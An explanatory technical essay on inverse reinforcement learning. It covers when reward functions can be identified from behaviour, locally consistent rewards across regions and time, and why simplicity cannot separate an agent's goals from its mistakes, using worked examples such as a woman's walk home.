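# Locally consistent reward functions: inferring an agent's objectives when its behaviour departs from optimality

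## The question and the concepts it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be an animal, a person or a machine. The observer has a model of the agent's environment and looks for a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation. The observed behaviour should be a good way of collecting reward under that function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as possible.

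*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave some of the first methods for solving it. The abstract of the 2000 paper names two uses for these methods. One is scientific, to find the reward that a natural system is optimising. A biologist may know that a foraging bee cares about nectar, distance and danger without knowing how much nectar makes up for a given amount of danger. McGill University (2024) teaches its students the examples of bee foraging and birdsong, citing Ng and Russell's introduction. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell had already hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, because such models are difficult to write by hand.

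The other use is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine picks up a skill from demonstrations. In a well-known case that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward function until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger case, in which Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

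A machine could also copy the demonstrator's behaviour. Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). If the surroundings change a little, copied behaviour may be useless, but the machine can still work out new behaviour from a reward function.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which animals and people often are not. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal action among the important problems for further work. The founding papers also left open whether an observer can still identify "locally consistent" reward functions "for specific regions in state space" when behaviour is "strongly inconsistent with optimality". The quoted wording is from the introduction to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with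 Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015). The hope is that behaviour that makes no sense as the pursuit of one objective may make sense as the pursuit of different objectives in different regions.

### A model of sequential choice

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

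$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s\right]$$

Suppose a woman walks home from work through a world with four states: office, square, park and home. The office leads only to the square. At the square she can take the street and be home in one step, or take the path into the park and be home in two. Every move works with certainty, and once home she stays there. Each period at home earns her a reward of 1, the other three states earn nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Being home is then worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

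To find the best policy, one works backwards with the Bellman equation. The best value of a state is the best sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The quantity in the square brackets, written $Q(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally afterwards. At the square, taking the street is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The park is worth 9 once she is in it, so taking the park path is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the optimal policy is to take the street. If the council digs up the street tomorrow, the instruction "take the street" becomes useless, but the reward function still implies the right choice, which is now the park.

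### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In IRL, everything in this example is known except the reward. The observer has either the agent's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward function that best explains the agent's behaviour.

Suppose that the woman goes through the park every evening. Let $h$ be the reward for a period at home and $x$ the reward for a period in the park. Leaving aside any reward for the square, which she collects either way, the street is worth $9h$ to her and the park path is worth $0.9x + 8.1h$. Her choice is optimal whenever $x$ is at least as large as $h$, so we can infer only that from her behaviour. With $h$ at 1, $x$ could be 1 or 1,000, and the rewards for office and square could be anything, since she passes through both on either route. The size of $x$ matters if the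 route changes. If one more stretch of dull road were added between the park and her house, a woman with $x$ = 1 would switch to the street, while a woman with $x$ = 1,000 would still walk through the park.

The set of all rewards that are compatible with the behaviour is the feasible reward set. For agents whose reward depends only on the state, Ng and Russell characterised it exactly. In the form in which The Gradient gives their condition, a policy that takes action $a_1$ in every state is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

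$$(P_{a_1}-P_{a})(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards of all the states, and $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities under the observed action and under an alternative. $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value function of the observed policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the observed action as under the alternative.

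A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour, because no other action would have earned the agent more. Teachers at the University of Edinburgh add that the same holds for every constant reward. Such rewards are degenerate because they fit the behaviour without explaining it. A subtler way to change the rewards is to add a bonus when the agent reaches a state and subtract it when the agent leaves. With the right adjustment for discounting, this doesn't change the best policy. The Edinburgh course credits this idea to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999.

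Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives, with some penalty on large values. They offered this as a heuristic, and the walk home shows why it is only that. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is weak, the sharpest separation gives the park a reward of 1 and her home a reward of −1. This implies that the woman dislikes being home, when she simply likes the detour. Researchers call a reward identifiable when the data determine it, up to changes that don't affect behaviour. Her reward is not identifiable, even with perfect data and a perfectly rational agent. Proofs of how far this ambiguity extends are part of the theory of the subject.

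### The soft-optimal agent

An optimal agent has no reason to vary its choices unless two actions tie, but real agents do vary them. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that the agent is soft-optimal (the literature also says Boltzmann-rational): it chooses better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. (Strictly, $Q$ must account for the agent's own noise at later choices, but this makes no difference in the example because the woman chooses only once.) Under the earlier rewards, with 1 for home and 0 for the park, the street is worth 9 and the park path 8.1. The woman then takes the street on about 71 per cent of evenings if $\sigma$ is 1, and on about 95 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.3. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, her behaviour approaches optimality, and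 as it grows, she comes closer to choosing each route half the time.

A rare mistake now counts as evidence against a reward function without ruling it out. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used this idea to derive a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge and the expert's actions. Behaviour can also now count against the zero reward, which predicts that both routes from the square are equally likely. A woman who takes the street on nineteen evenings out of twenty is strong evidence against it. However, doubling every reward and doubling $\sigma$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish an agent who pursues strong wants carelessly from one who pursues weak wants carefully.

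The soft-optimal agent also helps with a difficulty in the open question. Nguyen and colleagues take the question to imply that no single reward function is consistent with all of the agent's behaviour. Under strict optimality that can never be true, since a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. The question is meaningful only if the observer rules out degenerate rewards, or asks for a reward that makes the behaviour probable rather than just permissible. "Strongly inconsistent with optimality" then means that the best single reward from some reasonable class still predicts the agent's behaviour badly.

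### Three meanings of "local"

In the founding question, "local" refers to a region, which is a subset of the states. A reward function is locally consistent in this sense if the agent's behaviour inside the region is optimal or soft-optimal under it, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The region's exits are the states outside it that the agent can reach in one step, and the agent's behaviour near the edge depends on the values it assigns to them. In the walk home, the office and the square together form a region whose exits are the park and home, with values of 9 and 10 under the original rewards. Both states inside the region have a reward of zero, so the woman's behaviour there depends entirely on the exit values. If the observer assumed that all exits were worth the same, they would have to attribute her regular choice of the street to some dislike of the park path itself. A reward function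 for a region is therefore incomplete without the values the agent assigns to the exits.

Nguyen and colleagues start from the question about regions but formalise a problem about time. They divide a trajectory into segments, each with its own active reward, the reward function that governs the agent at that moment. Their switching model learns the reward functions together with the probabilities of changing from one to another. A NIPS reviewer also read the paper as a treatment of agents that change their objective during the recording.

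Dividing behaviour by region and dividing it by time give the same result if the active reward depends only on where the agent is. The results differ when the agent returns to the same place with a different purpose. Suppose a man crosses the square at six on his way to the baker, and again at ten past six on his way home. Dividing his evening by time allows a different reward for each crossing, but dividing the town by region allows only one reward for the square, so one of the crossings will look like a mistake. An observer can therefore distinguish the two kinds of locality only from records in which the agent visits the same state more than once.

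"Local" has another use in the literature on robot control. In 2012 Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, dropped the assumption that demonstrations are globally optimal and required only local optimality. The observer compares the demonstrated path with small variations on it, such as crossing the road a few metres earlier, and ignores the possibility that a very different route would have been better. The method still assumes one reward function for the whole task, and "local" describes how the agent's path is optimal under that function. The method can handle a driver who is stuck in a poor route but drives it smoothly, but it has trouble with one who changes his mind about where to go.

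### Three reasons for apparent suboptimality

Suppose the woman can also turn round halfway down the street, and one evening she does. She walks back to the square and goes home through the park. No sensible fixed reward makes this whole walk optimal in the observer's model, because a woman who wanted the park could have gone there at once. At least three quite different explanations could account for the walk.

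Her goal may have changed a minute after she set out, from getting home to getting some air. If so, two reward functions describe her better than one, and the switch between them reflects a real change in what she wants. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which a driver plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

Or she may have wanted the park all along and taken the street by mistake, out of habit. In that case her reward function never changed, and the error is in her planner, the rule by which an agent turns its reward function into behaviour. An observer who fits a separate reward to the first half of the walk will wrongly infer that she wanted to be on the street. To avoid this, the observer needs a good model of how people err, and none is available. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out that accurate models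 of human behaviour are still an open research topic after decades of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and behavioural economics. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), say that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is far more complex than any of the models in common use, which are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a relative of Boltzmann rationality called causal entropy maximisation.

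The remaining possibility is that she knew something the observer did not, because halfway down the street she saw a barrier at the far end. Every step was then optimal under one unchanging reward, given what she knew at the time. The observer's list of states needs repair, since it has no entry for "street closed". This explanation fits the toll-road driver just as well. If the description of the state includes the toll, a constant dislike of paying explains both the highway and the detour.

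The soft-optimal formula can describe either an agent that makes errors or an observer who lacks information. In the dynamic discrete choice models from economics that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always chooses the best action, but its reward includes small shocks that it can see and the observer cannot. If these shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the agent's choices look to the observer exactly like those of a soft-optimal agent. The parameter $\sigma$ is then the size of these shocks. In machine learning, the same parameter usually stands for randomness in the agent's own behaviour. Two researchers can therefore fit the same numbers to the same walks home and disagree about whether the woman ever made a mistake.

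## Theory: what behaviour in one region can determine

The constant reward is not the only one that the observer has to rule out before the founding question makes sense.

If rewards can depend on actions, any agent that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 1 for the action the agent always takes in that state and 0 for any other, so the agent receives the maximum possible reward in every period. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention rewards of this kind among the pathological solutions to IRL. Similarly, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Anyone who claims that behaviour is inconsistent with optimality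 therefore has to say which class of rewards fails to fit it.

### Choices that no reward explains

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who wants to convey a task to a reward-maximising agent using a Markov reward, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. The designer can easily convey a single policy by rewarding the right actions, unless that policy differs from another only in states that the agent never reaches. A set of acceptable policies is harder to convey, because the reward must make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

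Suppose the woman from the earlier example likes a change of scene, so she never takes the same route twice in a day. She walks to work by the street and back through the park, or the other way round. A Markov reward that makes both of these patterns optimal must give the two routes equal value both in the morning and in the evening, so taking the street both ways is optimal too. Abel and colleagues prove this in their paper's appendix for a world with two states and two actions, and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help. No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid either.

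An observer who has recorded only mixed days therefore has evidence against every reward on these states. Ties can explain why she uses both routes, but not why her evening choice always depends on her morning one. Adding "route taken this morning" to the state would solve the problem. So would using two reward functions, each active on different days, as switching models do.

Abel and colleagues also give a fast test for whether any reward expresses a task. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, a program computes how often the agent would take each action in each state, discounting later visits. A policy's total reward is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies. The program searches for rewards that give every acceptable policy the same total and make that total exceed those of the single-action variants by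 the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. The researchers tried 200 random tasks in each setting, in worlds with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some tasks had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers warn that such trends may not carry over to other environments.

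One of their theorems comes close to the founding question. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward works in both. The proof limits what the reward may depend on. If the reward could depend on actions, the designer could use a single reward to convey any one policy in both environments.

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) derives a contradiction from a single policy by assuming that the agent values only the final outcome, with no rewards along the way. In his example, an agent chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot and a carrot over a cookie. No values fit these choices if the agent would choose at random between equally valued options. If it can break ties in any way, the three foods must have equal value, and enough cycles like this would force everything to have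 equal value. Wentworth notes that the argument needs the restriction to final outcomes, because any value function is possible once the agent can receive rewards at each step. *A simple toy coherence theorem* keeps the same restriction.

Wentworth also observes that incoherence can show up in a small part of the record. If a stored list of Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, has 3, 5, 11 in a row, it contains an error, whatever the rest of the list contains. The corresponding check for an agent is whether a state's value equals the best value among the states the agent can reach next from it.

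### Three rooms

Circular choices also rule out rewards at every step, as long as these depend on the state alone. Take three rooms A, B and C, with a door between each pair. In each period the agent can move to either of the other rooms or stay where it is. It goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, for ever. With state rewards, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

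and the same three rooms are on offer everywhere. Going from A to B is optimal only if no room has a higher value than B. By the same reasoning, no room can have a higher value than C, and none a higher value than A. All three values must be equal, which makes all three rewards equal as well. Only a constant reward fits.

The agent may still be acting sensibly. A night watchman makes rounds like these because he doesn't want any room to go unchecked for long, but a state space that lists only the rooms doesn't record when he last checked each one.

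We now consider only the region {A, B} and treat C as an exit. We set $\gamma$ to 0.9 and assume that the agent values being in C at 1. The rewards R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 0.1 fit its behaviour. They give B a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 and A a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent does equally well going from A to B or to C, and equally well staying in B or leaving for C. Both of its choices are optimal, but only because of ties. No other reward would remove the ties, because going from A to B requires B to be worth at least as much as C, and leaving B for C requires C to be worth at least as much as B. R(B) must therefore be exactly 0.1, while R(A) can be any number up to 0.1. With room C left out of the analysis, the behaviour is compatible with a substantive claim about the agent, such as that it dislikes A.

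If each room is its own region, the ties disappear. For A, let the exits B and C be worth 2 and 1, with R(A) = 0. A is then worth 1.8, and B is strictly the best place to go. The same numbers work for the other two rooms with the names changed. Every step of the cycle is now strictly optimal within its own region, but the values contradict each other, since the agent values B above C while it is in A and C above B while it is in B. An observer who required each region's exit values to match the values inside its neighbours would again infer the constant reward.

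### All the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent

Ties are a weak basis for inference, because an agent that is indifferent between two rooms has no reason to choose the same one every time. Under soft optimality, an indifferent agent chooses each room equally often, so regularly choosing one is evidence that the agent values the rooms differently. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal agent's behaviour.

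Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for variety, which is $\sigma$ times the entropy of its choices (a measure of how spread out they are). This agent follows the soft-optimal formula, and the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the actions:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

Taking logarithms in the soft-optimal formula gives $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, one can solve for the reward:

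$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Cao and colleagues prove that any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability is compatible with any function $v$ that assigns values to the states. For each such pair, exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with values $v$, and the formula gives it. The observer can learn $\pi$ from long records, but behaviour in one environment contains no information about $v$. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free.

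The terms with $v$ are the familiar bonuses and deductions for reaching and leaving states. If the observer knows $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, these terms are the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal agent in a fixed environment.

The walk home shows how much difference $v$ can make. With $\sigma$ = 1, the woman took the street on 71 per cent of evenings. If the observer sets $v$ to zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of −0.34 for taking the street and −1.24 for taking the park path, so she seems to dislike the path itself. If the observer gives home a value of 10, the park 9 and the square 9.34, the formula gives zero for both actions, and her preference for the street comes entirely from wanting to be home. The two accounts predict the same walks, but their predictions would differ if the council built a short cut from the park to her door.

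According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly adopt the first account by assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on its immediate reward, as it would for a short-sighted agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar confusion in machines that learn rewards from people. Common methods assign a high reward to states that a person expects to lead to good things later, even if the states themselves offer no reward. In the paper's simple example, even a slight confusion of reward with value leads to severe misalignment when a machine optimises the learned reward.

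### Cutting out a region

Cao and colleagues treat whole environments. What follows for regions is a derivation from their formula, not a theorem of theirs. Call the region $D$ and separate the next states that lie inside it from the exits $e$:

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'\in D}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-\gamma\sum_{e\notin D}p(e|s,a)\,v(e)$$

For a state in the region, the formula uses the agent's choices there, the state's value and the values of the states one step away. The agent's behaviour elsewhere matters only through the exit values, which summarise everything the agent expects after leaving. Observers can therefore fit a reward to one region even if they cannot explain what the agent does in any other.

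A region with $m$ states still has $m$ free values inside it, but now it also has one for each exit. In the extreme case of a single state whose actions all lead to different exits, the reward for each action contains its own free value, so any reward fits any behaviour.

The observer can't avoid this by setting the exit values to zero, because the fitted reward will absorb them. If the true exit values are $V(e)$, and the values inside the region are right, the observer will recover

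$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{e\notin D}p(e|s,a)\,V(e)$$

For the region made up of the office and the square, this gives a reward of 9 for turning into the street and 8.1 for turning into the park, though the woman cares about neither. These numbers summarise her behaviour at the square well, but they become wrong once something changes beyond the exits, such as where she lives.

### Counting equations against unknowns

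If rewards may depend only on the state, a region can fail to fit. The reward $r(s)$ is then the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when one compares two actions $a$ and $b$:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\gamma\left(\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,b)\,v(s')\right)$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the whole environment if and only if some $v$ satisfies all these equations. There are $n(k-1)$ independent comparisons and only $n$ values, and adding the same number to every value leaves the comparisons unchanged, so most policies fit no state-only reward. For a region with $m$ states and $q$ exits, the same derivation gives the observer $m(k-1)$ equations and $m+q$ unknown values. Small regions have many exits for their size, so the observer has more unknown values per equation and more freedom to fit a reward.

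When every move works with certainty, the equations mean that the agent's odds of choosing one destination over another depend only on how much more it values the first. So if two states offer the same pair of destinations, the agent must choose between those destinations with the same odds in both states.

Suppose the agent in the three rooms follows its cycle 80 per cent of the time and takes each of the other two options 10 per cent of the time. It prefers B to C by eight to one from A, but C to B by eight to one from B. No state-only reward fits this behaviour in the region {A, B}, although one did fit when ties could count as optimal. In the region {A}, a state-only reward always fits. To find one, we can give each room the value $(\sigma/\gamma)\log\pi(a|A)+c$, where $a$ is the action that leads there and $c$ is any constant. With $\sigma$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the value of B is 2.31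 higher than that of each of the other two rooms. This method works for any single state whose actions lead to different places, whatever the agent does there. The reward for A can still be any number, since it changes with $c$, so the observer has learned only how the agent ranks the places it can go next.

A city grid shows how quickly the freedom disappears as regions grow. The agent can move in four directions from every crossing. A square block with $L$ crossings on each side contains $L^2$ states and has $4L$ exits, so the observer has $3L^2$ equations and $L^2+4L$ unknown values. The equations leave two degrees of freedom in these values undetermined, one for each colour if the crossings are coloured like a chessboard. Every move leads from one colour to the other, so raising all the values of one colour by the same amount changes no comparison.

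| Crossings per side | Equations | Adjustable values | Conditions that the behaviour must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 10 | 300 | 138 | 162 |

The last column is $2(L-1)^2$, two conditions for each small square of four neighbouring crossings. The agent can reach the north-east and south-west corners of such a square from either the north-west or the south-east corner, and the first condition is that its odds of choosing one over the other are the same from both. The second condition is the same comparison with the two pairs of corners swapped. If every small square in the block meets both conditions, a state-only reward exists for the whole block.

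The region's shape matters as well as its size. A row of 100 crossings along one street contains no small squares, so any behaviour along it that looks soft-optimal fits some state-only reward, just as at a single crossing. This is because the row has 202 exits whose values the observer doesn't know. If the observer knew those values from another source, most of the equations would test whether a state-only reward fits the behaviour.

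Local consistency is therefore easier to achieve in smaller regions, but also less informative. An observer who divides a city into single crossings can find a reward that fits each one, even if the agent moves at random. Fitting a reward to a ten-by-ten block involves 162 checks that could fail. With real records, these checks are less precise because the observer has to estimate the odds from a limited number of visits. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest by least squares, which in a sense make the reward depend on actions as little as possible. The remaining error could measure how inconsistent a region is.

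Even a perfect fit may leave part of the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If each action has a certain outcome, a reward that depends only on the state can be identified up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. On the chessboard, the two colours are not linked, so the reward has two free constants. If the agent can also wait at a crossing, only one constant remains.

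### Several environments and several agents

To identify rewards that depend on actions, the observer needs data that distinguish an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Watching the agent in two environments can provide such data. The extra stretch of road in the walk home did this informally by distinguishing a woman who mildly likes the park from one who loves it. Each environment gives a version of the reward formula with its own policy and unknown values. If the reward is the same in both, the observer can set the two versions equal, which gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is then usually identifiable up to a constant. It is enough for the environments to differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or for the agents to differ in their discount factors.

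In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for "sufficiently". They arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments in one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (its number of independent columns) is $2n-1$. If the two agents act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the simpler condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. Small errors can change a matrix's rank, so the test can mislead when the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case.

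An observer can't identify some rewards, however many agents they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one that develops on its own, such as the weather or a stock price. The woman can't stop the rain, so her route doesn't depend on whether she likes rain in itself. Her choices can still reveal whether she minds the park more when it rains, which is enough for many purposes. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a machine can use data from several agents to learn optimal behaviour in a new environment, even though the reward remains unknown.

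A second environment helps less in a region, because it comes with its own exit values. A block of three by three crossings has 9 values inside and 12 at its exits, so two environments give 42 unknowns but only 36 equations. Two environments are therefore too few for a block of this size, unless the observer knows something about the exits. The argument also assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. This is a strong assumption for an agent whose reward is supposed to change from place to place, and a stronger one when the two sets of records come from different people.

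A deadline can take the place of a second environment. In the last period before the deadline, the agent weighs only the immediate reward and the value of the final state, while in earlier periods it also weighs later rewards. Comparing its choices at different times before the deadline can therefore separate reward from value. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that this comparison identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the value of each final state, and the environment is varied enough. In a deterministic environment where the agent can wait at its starting point and reach any state within $d$ steps, $d+1$ steps are enough.

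### Assumptions about what rewards look like

The observer can also narrow the set by assuming that the reward has a simple form, commonly a weighted sum of a few known features such as distance, noise and greenery. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case and find that fewer features make identification easier. But if the agent cares about a feature missing from the list, the method will spread that feature's influence over the listed ones.

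*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the feasible set, and gives guarantees for how well an observer can estimate that reward from limited data. The rule gives the observer a definite target to estimate, but the agent's own reward may be a different member of the set.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the time-varying reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the agent's policy throughout, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible switches and that the computing time stays manageable. As an alternative, they look for rewards built from the fewest features,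 without knowing the features beforehand. That problem is harder, and they solve an approximate version.

An interval of time also has an exit, its last moment, and the agent's value function at that moment serves as the exit values. Shehab and colleagues show that the choice of this function doesn't affect whether a fixed reward exists for the interval. (Their printed proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, so the reward is no longer fixed. The claim is still correct, because one can add the same function to the values at every step and adjust the reward to match.) The choice does affect which reward the observer finds. The counting argument also applies, with an interval of $T$ steps giving $nkT$ equations for $nk$ unknown rewards and $nT$ unknown values. A single step can always be fitted, so testing the assumption of a fixed reward takes a longer interval.

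Two features of this method limit what it can infer about a person who changes her mind. The observer must know the agent's choice probabilities for every state at every step, which takes many recordings of the same schedule. The modelled agent also foresees every switch, because its values at each step include the rewards that will be active later. The woman who sets out for home and only then decides that she wants some air has no such foresight. The algorithm will still return an answer for her, since a new reward at every step fits any behaviour. If she regularly takes a wrong turning at the same minute, it may record the mistake as a brief change of goal.

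## Theory: telling a different goal from a mistake

A woman who takes the same wrong turning every evening may have a bad habit, or she may want something in the side street. The methods described so far choose between these explanations by assuming that the planner is optimal or soft-optimal and adjusting only the reward. An observer who doubts that assumption has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour.

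### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot determine both a person's reward function $R$ and their planner $p$, the function that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, so watching for longer would add nothing. Any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits everything the person does. Their first theorem states that for every reward function and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because a planner can return $\pi$ for every reward.

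Suppose the woman goes home through the park every evening. One pair gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake. Another pair gives her a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the same walk whatever the reward, so she wants nothing and walks by reflex. A third gives her a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always picks the worst action, so she dislikes the walk and every step of it is a mistake.

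The same reversal works for any planner $p$ and reward $R$. If we define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, then $-p$ with the reward $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ with $R$. So for every sensible account of the woman's behaviour, there is another in which she wants the opposite and is as bad at pursuing it as she was good at pursuing the original goal.

A second environment can separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows, but it doesn't help tell a different goal from a mistake. A woman who walks by reflex, or against her own wishes, can do so in both environments. A machine that has to act on her behalf could therefore serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. This is a worst-case result, and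 it holds because no reward function has been ruled out.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made an informal argument of this kind in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. The table predicts everything the person would do, including their mistakes, so an observer who wants to help them do better still has to work out which entries are mistakes.

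### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Short programs can also turn the policy into each of the three degenerate pairs. For some small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, therefore,

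$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\;\le\; K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\; K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

So the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of the woman's walk. A pair and its mirror image also have about the same complexity, since flipping two signs turns one into the other.

This depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the program for the true pair could be the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language with short programs for basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement.

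Two pairs of "about the same complexity" can still have very different prior probabilities. If each extra bit of program length halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of ten bits makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other. A simplicity rule could therefore favour a sensible pair over its mirror image. But it could equally favour the mirror image, depending on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, and the length of a command is poor evidence of what a person wants.

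Armstrong and Mindermann also think that sensible pairs are much more complex than degenerate ones, because they have to specify how strongly each human bias acts in each situation. They state this only as a conjecture, and support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Their main conclusion holds without it, because if a sensible pair were just as simple as the degenerate ones, the observer would still need something other than simplicity to choose between them.

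### Extra assumptions and other data

The theorem allows planners that nobody would seriously attribute to a person. We can rule out two of the three degenerate pairs by assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, and that they would behave differently if they wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observers should make such assumptions, which they call normative. But they argue that behaviour can't justify them, because the excluded pairs predict the behaviour perfectly. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

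With a few such assumptions, it may be possible to infer the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one approach promising. It starts with a flexible planner that is close to soft-optimal, then adapts it to a person's systematic errors. Other researchers add known flaws to the planner by hand. Both approaches work only if the initial guess about the person is roughly right.

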